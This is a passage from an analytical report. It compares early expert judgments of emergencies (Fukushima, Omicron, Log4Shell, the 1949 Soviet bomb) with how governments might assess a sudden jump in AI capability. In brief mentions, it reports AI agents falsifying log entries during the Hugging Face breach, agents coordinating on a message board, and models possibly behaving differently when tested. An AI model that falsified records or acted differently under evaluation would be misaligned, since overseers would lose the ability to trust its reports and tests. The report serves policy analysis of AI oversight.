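independent advisers. Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. At Fukushima, American and Japanese regulators both believed that Unit 4's fuel pool had lost water, but they were reasoning from the same explosion.

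Unequal blame can lead advisers to warn about unlikely threats. If an adviser expects 20 times as much blame for missing a threat as for a false alarm, they minimize their expected blame by warning whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Most warnings near that threshold will be false, even if the adviser judges every probability correctly.

Experts have been blamed both for raising alarms and for giving reassurance. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond an army base, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over reassurances they had given before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, although an appeals court later acquitted the scientists. Advisers therefore have a reason to play a threat down if they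 remember the swine flu case, or to play it up if they remember L'Aquila.

In some of the best direct evidence on expert forecasts, the experts underestimated the threat. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked 140 British experts to predict four COVID-19 figures for the end of the year, giving for each a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the right answer. Well-judged ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and their predictions substantially underestimated the pandemic. Members of the public did worse. The survey took place months after the virus appeared, so experts would probably find forecasting even harder in the first week of a new threat.

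Officials and journalists can also turn a worst case into a forecast. In July 2009, the British government told hospitals to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths from swine flu. The figure was based on the assumptions that 30 percent of about 62 million people would fall ill and that 0.35 percent of those would die. News reports gave the total far more prominence than the assumptions. The government cut its worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and an official review later counted 457 deaths.

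Multiplying pessimistic assumptions makes this mistake worse. If there is a 5 percent chance that the number of patients is as high as assumed, and an independent 5 percent chance that the fatality rate is as high as assumed, the chance of both is 1 in 400. A hospital may still want to prepare for that case, but the resulting death estimate is a poor guide to what will probably happen.

### Two alarms that faded

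Less famous alarms help balance the well-known emergencies, and two recent ones show how such alarms can end.

On October 25, 2022, the developers of OpenSSL announced that in a week they would fix a flaw they rated critical, their highest rating. They gave no technical details, and Infosecurity Magazine reported rumors that the flaw could be as bad as Heartbleed. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, delayed its next release to mid-November to include the fix, according to Phoronix's *OpenSSL Outlines Two High Severity Vulnerabilities*.

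When the developers released the repair on November 1, they lowered the rating from critical to high. OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains that the flaw let an attacker write four bytes past the end of a reserved space in memory, which can sometimes let the attacker run code. Several organizations had tested the flaw during the week and found that on some Linux systems the four bytes landed in memory the program was not yet using. Many modern systems also have protections that turn such an attack into a crash.

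The first rating was a reasonable reading of the code, and outside testing corrected it before most people knew what the flaw was. The score for Log4j's second flaw had moved the other way, from low to very high, so early software ratings can err in either direction.

The coronavirus variant BA.2.86 looked at first like a repeat of Omicron. Israel published its first genome on August 13, 2023. By August 18, laboratories had found six unrelated cases in four countries, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant V-23AUG-01 (BA.2.86)* (2023). The variant had many mutations, and the British patient had not traveled recently, which suggested that it was already spreading undetected, but six cases were too few to show how fast it was spreading.

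CDC issued its first assessment on August 23, and expected tests and treatments to work and the updated vaccines to reduce severe illness (CIDRAP, *CDC weighs risk of BA.2.86 COVID-19 lineage*). Early laboratory results were less reassuring, and CDC's *Current landscape of SARS-CoV-2 lineages* mentions that antibodies were much less able to block the variant. On August 29, however, Britain's experts found "no clear signal of growth" in any individual country (UKHSA).

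BA.2.86 never caused a large wave, but its descendant JN.1 did. JN.1 had one more important change in the spike protein, which helped it evade antibodies. It became the most common variant in the United States around the end of 2023 and dominated worldwide early in 2024, but there was no clear evidence that it caused more severe illness.

The August finding was correct about BA.2.86 at the time, but anyone who took it to mean that the whole lineage had failed was proved wrong within four months. Whether BA.2.86 counts as a false alarm depends on the cutoff date and on whether its descendants are included.

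### What advisers can correct in the first week

Adjusting for delay requires only the daily case counts and a rough idea of how long patients take to die. Suppose there are 12,800 cases and 5 deaths, cases double every 3 days, and death comes 14 days after diagnosis. The crude ratio of deaths to cases is 0.04 percent. But the 5 people who died were among the first 500 or so cases, diagnosed at least 14 days ago, which gives a ratio of 1 percent. With so few deaths, the 95 percent range is about 0.3 to 2.3 percent.

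Ascertainment is harder to correct because the missed infections are not in the case records. Lipsitch and colleagues list several methods, roughly in the order they become practical. Surveillance at selected clinics and tests of travelers can come early, while blood surveys come later. Investigators can also follow healthy people who have been near a patient and test them whether or not they fall ill.

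Until such data arrive, advisers can state a range for ascertainment. If between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 infections are diagnosed, the virus in this example kills between 0.006 and 0.5 percent of the people it infects. That range is too wide for planning hospital beds, but it shows that a fatality rate of 2 percent is unlikely and that ascertainment is now the largest gap in the evidence. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* recommends a similarly coarse first judgment, with each early measure sorted into one of two levels, low to moderate or moderate to high, and finer distinctions left for later.

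Advisers can also announce in the first week what evidence would change their minds. Suppose they believe that a disease kills 0.1 percent of diagnosed patients but fear that it kills 1 percent. They could follow 500 newly diagnosed patients and agree to raise the estimate if three or more die by a fixed date. They would raise it wrongly about 1 time in 70 if the true figure is 0.1 percent, and correctly about 7 times in 8 if it is 1 percent. For BA.2.86, the condition could have been that the variant or a descendant showed sustained growth in any one country, and its descendant JN.1 would have met it that autumn.

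## How much standing expert networks explain the fast cases

A test such as "sustained growth in any one country" is useful only if somebody is already measuring growth there. For BA.2.86, this required laboratories to keep sequencing ordinary samples after the initial concern had faded. A *standing network* is a set of experts, laboratories or agencies with working channels and agreed roles before an event. Governments can fund such networks in advance, so speed is much easier to plan for if it depends on them than if it depends on gifted people who happen to be on duty.

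### What was in place before Omicron

| Part of the system | Started | What it did in November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana Harvard partnership | 1996, for HIV research | sequenced a random selection of samples every week |
| GISAID database | 2008, for influenza | let laboratories compare genomes within hours |
| Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa | mid-2020 | identified the lineage and looked for it in other provinces |
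| Pango system for naming lineages | 2020 | gave the lineage one name for everybody |
| WHO's advisory group on virus evolution | 2020, as a working group | recommended that WHO call it a variant of concern |

The two oldest parts had nothing to do with coronaviruses at first. Botswana's laboratory had the machines and trained staff because many years of HIV research funding had paid for them. GISAID's terms require anyone who uses a genome to credit the laboratory that supplied it, which makes scientists more willing to upload results before they publish. South Africa's network linked university and public laboratories, with government money provided through the South African Medical Research Council.

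This system also found little-known variants. Viana and colleagues mention C.1.2, a lineage that caused an estimated 2 to 5 percent of cases in South Africa's Delta wave and never became a variant of concern. When Omicron appeared, the network confirmed it in two more provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and the Western Cape, within four days of the first sequencing result from Gauteng. Without an existing network, it would have been hard to recruit laboratories, agree on methods and get permission to share samples in that time.

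Botswana provides the best evidence that routine sequencing, more than alertness, explains fast detection. Its weekly random sequencing found the lineage a day or two before South Africa did, where somebody had to notice that a test looked odd. If a new variant causes 5 percent of infections, a laboratory that sequences 50 random samples has a 92 percent chance of detecting it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the variant causes 1 percent, the chance is 39 percent. Botswana's laboratory was also somewhat lucky, since its first four genomes all came from one group of travelers.

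### Four variants compared

Comparing Omicron with earlier variants holds the disease and much of the science constant. WHO's list gives only the month of the earliest known specimen for the first three variants, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible intervals for them.

| Variant | Earliest known specimen | WHO's date of designation | Days between | Makes the S-gene probe fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
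| Alpha | September 2020, Britain | December 18, 2020 | 79–108 | yes |
| Beta | May 2020, South Africa | December 18, 2020 | 201–231 | no |
| Delta | October 2020, India | May 11, 2021 | 192–222 | no |
| Omicron | November 8, 2021, South Africa | November 26, 2021 | 18 | yes |

The two variants that appeared where a sequencing network was already running had the shortest intervals, which fits the idea that networks matter. Britain started a national sequencing consortium in March 2020, months before Alpha appeared. South Africa's network was still forming around the time of Beta's earliest specimen, and India set up its own in December 2020, two months after Delta's earliest specimen.

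But those two variants, Alpha and Omicron, also had the deletion that shows up in an ordinary PCR test, so a laboratory that suspects a new variant can sequence the samples with that result first. If the variant causes 2 percent of infections, eight well-chosen samples may all contain it, while a random search would need about 400 samples to find eight. Nobody can tell from this table how much the marker and the network each contributed, because it covers only four variants and the two always occur together. Botswana's discovery shows that the marker wasn't essential, but not how long South Africa would have taken without it.

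Omicron also spread faster. If laboratories sequence 1 in 1,000 infections, a variant will typically have caused about 1,000 infections before they detect it, which takes ten doublings from a single case. That is 30 days if infections double every 3 days, and 100 days if they double every 10. The same network would therefore appear about three times as fast against the faster variant. Sequencing ten times as many samples would save 3.3 doublings, or 10 days for the fast variant and 33 for the slow one, so a better network gains the most time against threats that grow slowly. Omicron was also easier to detect because South Africa had few other infections at the time, whereas Alpha and Delta first appeared among far more.

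The procedure had also changed, but that cannot be the main reason WHO designated Omicron so quickly. WHO published its working definition of a variant of concern only in February 2021, after the dates for Alpha and Beta, and the definition was then in place for months before WHO applied it to Delta.

The starting dates are also uncertain. Viana and colleagues place the emergence of the first variants of concern between October and December 2020, which conflicts with a Beta specimen from May. Beta's interval would be 48 to 78 days if it started in October, instead of about seven months. That would still be more than twice as long as Omicron's, even though the country and many of the scientists were the same. By the time Omicron appeared, those scientists had spent a year tracking variants and had learned what to look for.

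### What preparation achieved for software flaws

A single engineer at Alibaba explained Log4Shell in an email without needing an expert network, as Mehta of Google had done for Heartbleed. But Apache had a published address for such reports and the authority to assign its own CVE numbers, so Log4Shell had an official name one day after it became public.

Preparation mattered more afterward. CISA had already created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with technology and security companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, its members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. They also shared some material that they never published. The figure of 17 comes from CISA, which had reason to show that its new partnership worked, though other people the Board interviewed also praised it. The response was still partly improvised, since the partnership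 was less than a year old and CISA did not set up the chat channels it used until the emergency had begun.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used a framework to score Log4Shell and decide how much of the government needed to respond. It had built the framework after learning from serious flaws in Microsoft's email server software earlier in 2021. The European officials in the 2026 tabletop exercises had no comparable way of deciding whether they faced a crisis.

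Israel had prepared for the harder problem of finding which systems were exposed. Its National Cyber Directorate combined scans from inside and outside networks with a detailed inventory of systems and data from internet providers. It saw about 3 million attempts to exploit the flaw and told the Board that it had closed the vulnerability relatively quickly. However, the British and Israeli agencies were describing their own work, and the Board published no repair times for comparing them with other countries.

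The Board also concluded that the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had practiced their response procedures. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews after the event, when a team that had done well would naturally describe its procedures as mature. The Board acknowledged that it had not reached some sectors, including makers of medical devices and home networking equipment.

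Researchers at the University of Michigan were prepared for Heartbleed because in 2013 they had released ZMap, a program that could contact every public address on the internet in about 45 minutes. When the flaw became public the next April, they only had to write the test for it. The Shadowserver Foundation also had a scanner when React2Shell appeared, but its first probe still missed many vulnerable servers.

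### Fukushima and Twitter

Experienced organizations were on call during the Fukushima accident and still made serious mistakes. The Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident* describes what Britain's weather service brought to SAGE in 2011. Its model of how material spreads through the air dated from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The Met Office had already worked extensively with the government's radiation health experts and had a formal international role in forecasting the spread of pollution.

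It lacked information about the release. Its first forecasts assumed that one unit of a single substance was escaping, much as SPEEDI's operators had assumed in Japan. The forecasters then moved to "what-if" scenarios. Their global weather model had a resolution of 25 kilometers, so only one or two grid cells separated Japan's coast from its central mountains, and the model could represent little of how the terrain steered the wind. The American NRC also had staff and procedures for a nuclear emergency, but its chairman wrongly told Congress that a pool was dry. The experts needed a measurement of the water level, which more meetings could not provide.

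Log4Shell is a different kind of counterexample, because much of the useful information spread outside any official network. Many of the people the Board interviewed said that their first warning, or one of the first, came from social media, especially Twitter. Security researchers used it to post signs of attack, ways to block them and new tricks that attackers were using to get past filters. Twitter had no agreed roles, so nobody was responsible for checking posts, and defenders struggled to find authoritative advice. CISA released vetted material on the fourth day, but it also passed on some guidance that it had not validated and asked readers to check it themselves.

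The evidence supports a limited version of the claim about networks. Experts could work out the mechanism of a software flaw without them, and having them was not enough at Fukushima, where the instruments had failed. Networks come closest to being necessary for finding out who is exposed. A single scientist, however talented, could not have shown within four days that Omicron was in three South African provinces, and no engineer could have told Israel which of its power companies ran Log4j without some record of their systems. When experts are assessing consequences, networks mainly help them collect results sooner once patients have fallen ill or attackers have acted.

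Talent and preparation are also hard to separate. Vermeulen's observation at Lancet came from her own alertness, but it led to results because her colleagues could sequence the samples and knew whom to call.

### Which networks have grown stronger or weaker

Britain made its improvised nuclear team permanent. Eight public bodies, together called Joint Agency Modelling, now prepare an agreed view for SAGE of the most likely release and the reasonable worst case. According to the Met Office, as of 2021 the government funded the arrangement and the agencies practised it regularly. SAGE should therefore get a consistent set of scenarios sooner than it did in 2011, though it would still depend on a damaged reactor's owner for readings from inside the reactor.

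In January 2025, the United States lost the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell. The acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of the Board and all the department's other advisory committees, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

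Losing the Board makes little difference to the first week of an emergency, because it never worked at that speed. Its Log4j review took nearly 136 days. In a report on its first review, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) said that it had too few staff, that members had filled the gaps in their own time, and that it needed a limited subpoena power because some organizations had refused to provide information. It called Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation, since few of the companies involved were under investigation. But without such reviews, experts have fewer chances to learn whether their early judgments were right. The Board found, for example, that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many had predicted.

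Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would create a successor and extend its work to AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up an independent five-member board with subpoena power and a voluntary system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the other bill on November 18. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

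The CVE program, which has numbered software flaws since 1999, nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, disclosed that its US government contract was about to expire. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last moment, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. Hours earlier, some of the program's board members had announced a separate foundation to keep it going, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). In January 2026, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March," according to longform.social (2026), but even the board had not seen the new contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

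By the autumn of 2026, the program's main difficulty was the volume of new entries. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported more than 67,000 by mid-September, or about 260 a day. AI tools that find flaws account for part of the increase. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new entries contain no identifier that a computer can read. Such an entry still gives people a common name for the flaw, but a hospital's scanner cannot automatically match it to its software. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the entries. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported that the official who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of flaws was leaving.

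HIV funding trained many of the people in southern Africa who found Omicron, and in 2025 the United States cut much of its support for HIV programs and medical research in the region. The cuts were not aimed at variant surveillance, but they put it at risk because a laboratory that loses its HIV staff also loses people who can sequence a coronavirus. The US government also announced that year that it would leave WHO.

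Networks can also weaken when reporting a threat harms those who report it, as South African scientists warned after the travel bans of 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board was similarly worried by press reports that China had punished Alibaba after its engineer reported Log4Shell to Apache. The board asked the Chinese government about any penalty and got no answer.

### The counterparts in AI

The AI networks are young. Britain and the United States set up their institutes, now called AISI and CAISI, after a summit in November 2023, and an international network of such institutes first met a year later. Their preparation already saves time, because AISI can run a new model on cyber ranges it has built.

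| Function | Omicron | Software flaws | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sampling | weekly sequencing of random samples | scans of the whole internet | tests of leading models around their release |
| Shared data | GISAID | public code and lists of affected products | some joint tests, while companies hold most records |
| Common naming | Pango lineages | CVE numbers | developers' own product names |
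| Authority to declare | WHO | CISA, for US civilian agencies | the director of the US National Security Agency, by secret criteria |

The most important gap is in sampling. Botswana's laboratory did not depend on anyone bringing it a suspicious sample, whereas AISI, CAISI and METR mostly test models that a company has released or is about to release. Even perfect testing around releases would have missed the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

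Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The companies also largely investigate and report their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. As a partial remedy, Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in June 2026 that would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This rule would not have sped up OpenAI's public admission, which came a day after the company discovered its role. But if it had covered the alert of June 27, the government would have heard about the agents' message board by July 4, a week before the breach.

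A smaller problem is that one name can refer to different versions of a model. AISI tested two versions of "Claude Mythos Preview" a month apart and got different results. A CVE entry is supposed to list which versions of a program have the flaw, and virologists gave Omicron's sublineages their own labels. AI evaluators have no equivalent catalog of model versions and the abilities found in each, so a government may not know whether two reports describe the same system.

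In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the authority to declare an AI model a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Once a model is designated, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of early access. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers do the technical assessment and that the NSA keep the final decision.

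Secrecy is useful here because a published test would help developers tune their models to it and might show attackers what to try. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from comparing assessments of a covered frontier model, as outsiders could with Omicron. WHO's criteria were public, so they could see why Britain's technical group had chosen a lower label for the same virus.

Chatham House recommends giving the international network of institutes a formal role in crises and using it to host rapid-response teams. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers, which most other public bodies lack. Because trust between governments is limited, Chatham House suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence. A team of allies would be quicker to arrange than a global one, but China is outside the network, and some of the most capable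 open-weight models come from Chinese companies. GISAID was not limited to allied countries in November 2021, when laboratories in southern Africa and Hong Kong used it to share Omicron genomes.

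## Where these precedents fit an AI capability jump and where they fail

Laboratories in southern Africa and Hong Kong could compare Omicron genomes because each genome is a sequence of about 30,000 genetic letters, and two laboratories that sequence the same sample correctly get the same letters. An AI model can be written down just as exactly, as a fixed list of numbers called weights, but nobody can tell what the model can do by reading them.

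### A fixed text and a moving score

Evaluators have to run a model to learn what it can do, and the result depends on how they elicit its capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9 percent on the same games with another. Heartbleed was easier to characterize, because any programmer who read the faulty lines of OpenSSL could see that a check was missing.

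But in the older cases, reading the genome or the code mainly helped experts decide what to test first. Virologists with the full Omicron genome still had to mix the virus with blood to measure immune escape, and the result depended on which test they used. Cloudflare's engineers had all of OpenSSL's code and still thought Heartbleed might not be able to expose a private key.

Genome sequencing can show health officials that an assessment of a virus is out of date. When the variant BA.2.86 gave rise to the more successful JN.1, for example, laboratories could see the new mutation in its genome. But a model can gain an ability without any change in its weights if someone improves the software around it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. In such cases, checking the weights would not reveal that an earlier assessment of the model was out of date.

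A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, as Somani and colleagues warned in 2025, whereas a virus in a laboratory dish cannot react to being studied.

### From mutations to antibodies, from weights to abilities

Earlier experiments had linked particular mutations to weaker antibody binding, so Britain's advisers could judge within an hour that antibodies would work less well against Omicron. The AI equivalent would be known links between patterns in a model's weights and abilities such as writing an attack on a web browser. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* are trying to find such links by working out which parts of a model carry out which computations.

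Interpretability methods are not yet advanced enough for emergency use, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The two researchers, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, judge that interpretability cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. They contrast it with a problem inspectors faced under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

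Universal acceptance is a higher standard than virologists met in November 2021, when they knew that Omicron would escape immunity but not by how much. Interpretability could help in the first week just by showing that a new model had some internal machinery for hacking that its predecessor lacked. To recognize such machinery, however, researchers would first have to match it to tested abilities in several older models, as virologists had done with Beta's mutations. AISI, CAISI and METR based their published judgments in 2025 and 2026 on how models performed, not on matches of this kind.

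Trends partly make up for the missing theory. Developers can forecast a model's performance from the computing power used to train it, and AISI forecast cyber abilities from the results of earlier models. But new models repeatedly exceeded AISI's forecasts, and no trend can predict a capability jump. The antibody experiments, by contrast, still correctly predicted the direction of change for Omicron, although it had far more mutations than earlier variants.

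### Who holds the evidence

Anyone could read Log4j's code, and scientists worldwide could download the Omicron genome. But the developer of a closed model decides who may test it and on what terms, much as TEPCO controlled the data from Fukushima Daiichi. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a handful of companies also have most of the technical expertise. It predicts that voluntary sharing with the government will become inadequate as the companies have more to lose from openness.

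Open-weight models avoid this problem, and developers of closed models often give outsiders access. OpenAI let independent investigators in soon after the Hugging Face breach, though it limited what they could study. It also let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol but had the right to approve METR's report.

The comparison with TEPCO is too pessimistic in one respect. TEPCO's engineers could not read their own gauges, so no law could have revealed the water level in Unit 1. An AI developer can rerun its model whenever it likes, and if a company has the evidence but is slow to share it, a law can shorten the delay.

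*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes rules that already set reporting deadlines. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. All these deadlines apply only after an incident. If a developer finds in a private test that its model is far better at hacking than anyone expected, nobody has been harmed yet, and the developer may not have to report anything.

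### Counting what is exposed

Within two days, researchers could count the popular websites still vulnerable to Heartbleed. A developer can count the people with access to a closed model, but the harm depends on what they later do.

Suppose a million people can use a model that is good at breaking into networks. Somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them try it, and each makes between 1 and 100 attempts. Each attempt succeeds 7 to 65 percent of the time, the range that AISI's first ten runs of Claude Mythos Preview left open. The expected number of break-ins is

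users × share who try × attempts per person × success rate

which is anywhere from 0.7 to 65,000. If more testing fixes the success rate at 30 percent, the range is still 3 to 30,000. The uncertainty that remains is about people, and the testers cannot reduce it by running the model again.

Log4Shell posed this problem too, since the harm depended on what attackers chose to do. But CISA could at least publish a list of products that contained Log4j. If a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, no agency can list the exposed systems in advance. Even the AISI staff who built the Zero Energy range didn't know all its weaknesses.

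For open-weight models, even the number of users is uncertain, because one person may download a model and never run it, while another may use a single download to serve thousands of customers.

### A jump without a first day

The flawed version of OpenSSL has a release date, but a model's ability may have no clear starting date because it develops during training. It may fail most of the time in one saved checkpoint and work fairly often in the next. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had finished its range, but the ability to do so may have appeared earlier.

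The older threats also had uncertain beginnings. Viana and colleagues could date Omicron's common ancestor only to a three-week period.

A developer can create a clear starting date by choosing a threshold in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require *frontier safety policies*, which commit a developer to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. In a voluntary Chinese framework, crossing a "yellow line" triggers extra oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release. But the recorded date of a crossing still depends on elicitation, so a team with a better harness might record it weeks before another team.

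The European code also asks developers to estimate when their models might pass their highest tier of risk. Because a capability jump is a rise beyond what people expected, a dated forecast makes it easier to tell whether one has happened. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy, for example, made it clear that the institute had not expected the result.

### What is easier with AI

Patients differ in age, health and past infections, so doctors need to study many of them to measure how severe a disease is. Copies of a model are identical, and evaluators can test them in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so eleven runs of that length would take almost twenty days one after another but less than two days in parallel.

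Identical copies also repeat the same failures. If a faulty harness keeps a model from using a tool, every run will fail the same way, and adding runs will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. A second team that builds its own test can expose the error.

Software can record every action an AI agent takes and much of its written reasoning, whereas Fukushima's operators had to rely on memory for the position of a crucial valve. But a complete log can be too long for people to read, and agents can falsify entries, as investigators of the Hugging Face breach found.

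AI models have no incubation period, so a tester can see at once whether an attack on a simulated network has worked. But criminals need time to learn what a new model can do, so a low level of harm soon after a release is as hard to interpret as low hospital admissions were in the first weeks of Omicron.

The most important advantage is that a developer can sometimes withdraw access to a model, as OpenAI did when it locked away the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. No government could have done the same with Omicron. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy, so it can't work for open-weight models. Wasil and colleagues warn that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond.

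### The Soviet bomb of 1949

All these comparisons assume that somebody can examine the model. If a rival country has made a secret advance, a better precedent may be the first Soviet atomic test, on August 29, 1949, which the United States detected from the air.

The Soviet test came much earlier than most experts expected. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 both General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, its leading scientist, thought the Soviets were a decade away. By 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

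The US Air Force had nevertheless started looking. Its weather planes carried filter papers that caught dust, and technicians checked the papers for radioactivity. On September 3, a paper exposed for three hours over the North Pacific gave 85 counts a minute. Northrup and Rock, who worked on the detection program, recall that the Air Force had lowered the alert threshold from 100 to 50 only a month earlier.

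This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111, according to the historian Burr (2009). One simple rule estimates the probability of success after n straight failures as 1/(n + 2), which here gives a 1 in 113 chance of a bomb. The new alert was therefore very probably false before anyone looked more closely. For a bomb to be more likely than not, the evidence had to be more than 112 times as probable with a bomb as without one.

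Better evidence came quickly. A second paper from the same plane gave 153 counts a minute. Repeated measurements showed the radioactivity fading as fresh fission products do. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

On September 9, in *Report of Surveilance* (1949), CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter still listed four possible explanations: a bomb in Asia, a volcano, gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. Chemists could narrow these down because different sources leave different mixtures of radioactive atoms.

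The mixture also works as a clock. Suppose an explosion produces two substances with half-lives of 13 and 64 days. The ratio of the first to the second after t days is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t(1/13 − 1/64))

so it halves about every 16 days. If it has fallen to 70 percent of its starting value, the explosion happened a little over eight days ago. Meteorologists made a separate estimate by tracing the air back across the Pacific.

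A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, reviewed the evidence with Oppenheimer and others. On September 20, it supported the Air Force's conclusion that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. President Truman's aides met on September 23 to plan the announcement, and someone suggested waiting a few days for more chemical analysis. Then a caller warned them that a rumor was about to become public, and Truman announced the test at once, 25 days after the explosion and 20 days after the first sample.

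| Question | Judgment in September 1949 | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a bomb? | yes | plutonium in Alaskan rainwater confirmed an explosion |
| What kind? | plutonium, surrounded by uranium | |
| When did it explode? | within a few days in late August | the time to within ten minutes |
| Where? | somewhere in Asia | Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan |
| How powerful was it? | no close estimate | about 20 kilotons |
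| How many more were there? | unknown | probably only a handful that could be delivered by the end of 1951 |

Analysts worked out the explosion's time, place and power from faint sound waves that they found only when they reexamined old recordings. They could not have answered the last question with any amount of fallout from one explosion, because the fallout contained no evidence about the factories that made the bomb.

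Estimates of those factories' output changed sharply after the test. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* allowed for at most 50 Soviet bombs in 1955, even if the first was ready by 1950. Its April 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* projected 25 to 45 by mid-1951 and suggested planning for 120 to 200 by mid-1954. The later report called its stockpile figures "highly tentative," and the State Department and all three armed services dissented from parts of it. If Burr is right that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951, the estimate for that year was several times too high, though the stockpile may also have included bombs that could not be delivered.

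### Does 1949 fit a rival's AI advance?

A government that suspects a rival of a secret AI breakthrough is in much the same position as the US government was in 1949. The rival won't provide a sample, and the government most wants to know how large the rival's program is and what it will produce next.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a laboratory can train and test an AI model without releasing anything that would show what the model can do, whereas a nuclear bomb exploded in the open air spreads fallout across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that satellites and intercepted signals would miss some dangerous violations. It therefore adds short-notice inspections and channels for insiders to report what they know.

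Other proposals involve looking for the resources a secret project needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching social media and news reports for signs of hidden data centers, and warns that inspectors would struggle if a developer spread its training over many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes interviewing researchers and watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals. This evidence could reveal that a project exists, but inspectors could infer little from it about how well the resulting model works.

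American analysts had the same kind of evidence before 1949 and misread it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium was useful for extracting uranium, and that much was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted this because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in the Soviet Union. They also assumed that Western export controls were working.

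An analyst today would be making a similar argument if they concluded from chip export controls that a rival could not have trained a powerful model. The argument might be correct, but it would depend on there being no smuggling, no more efficient method and no unknown supply. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

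A published model is much better evidence than fallout because outsiders can run it, as American evaluators could with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But their estimate of how far it lagged applied only to the model DeepSeek had released. The first physical evidence of a secret model might come from its use in an attack, and the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it would be to trace such an attack to the model's owner.

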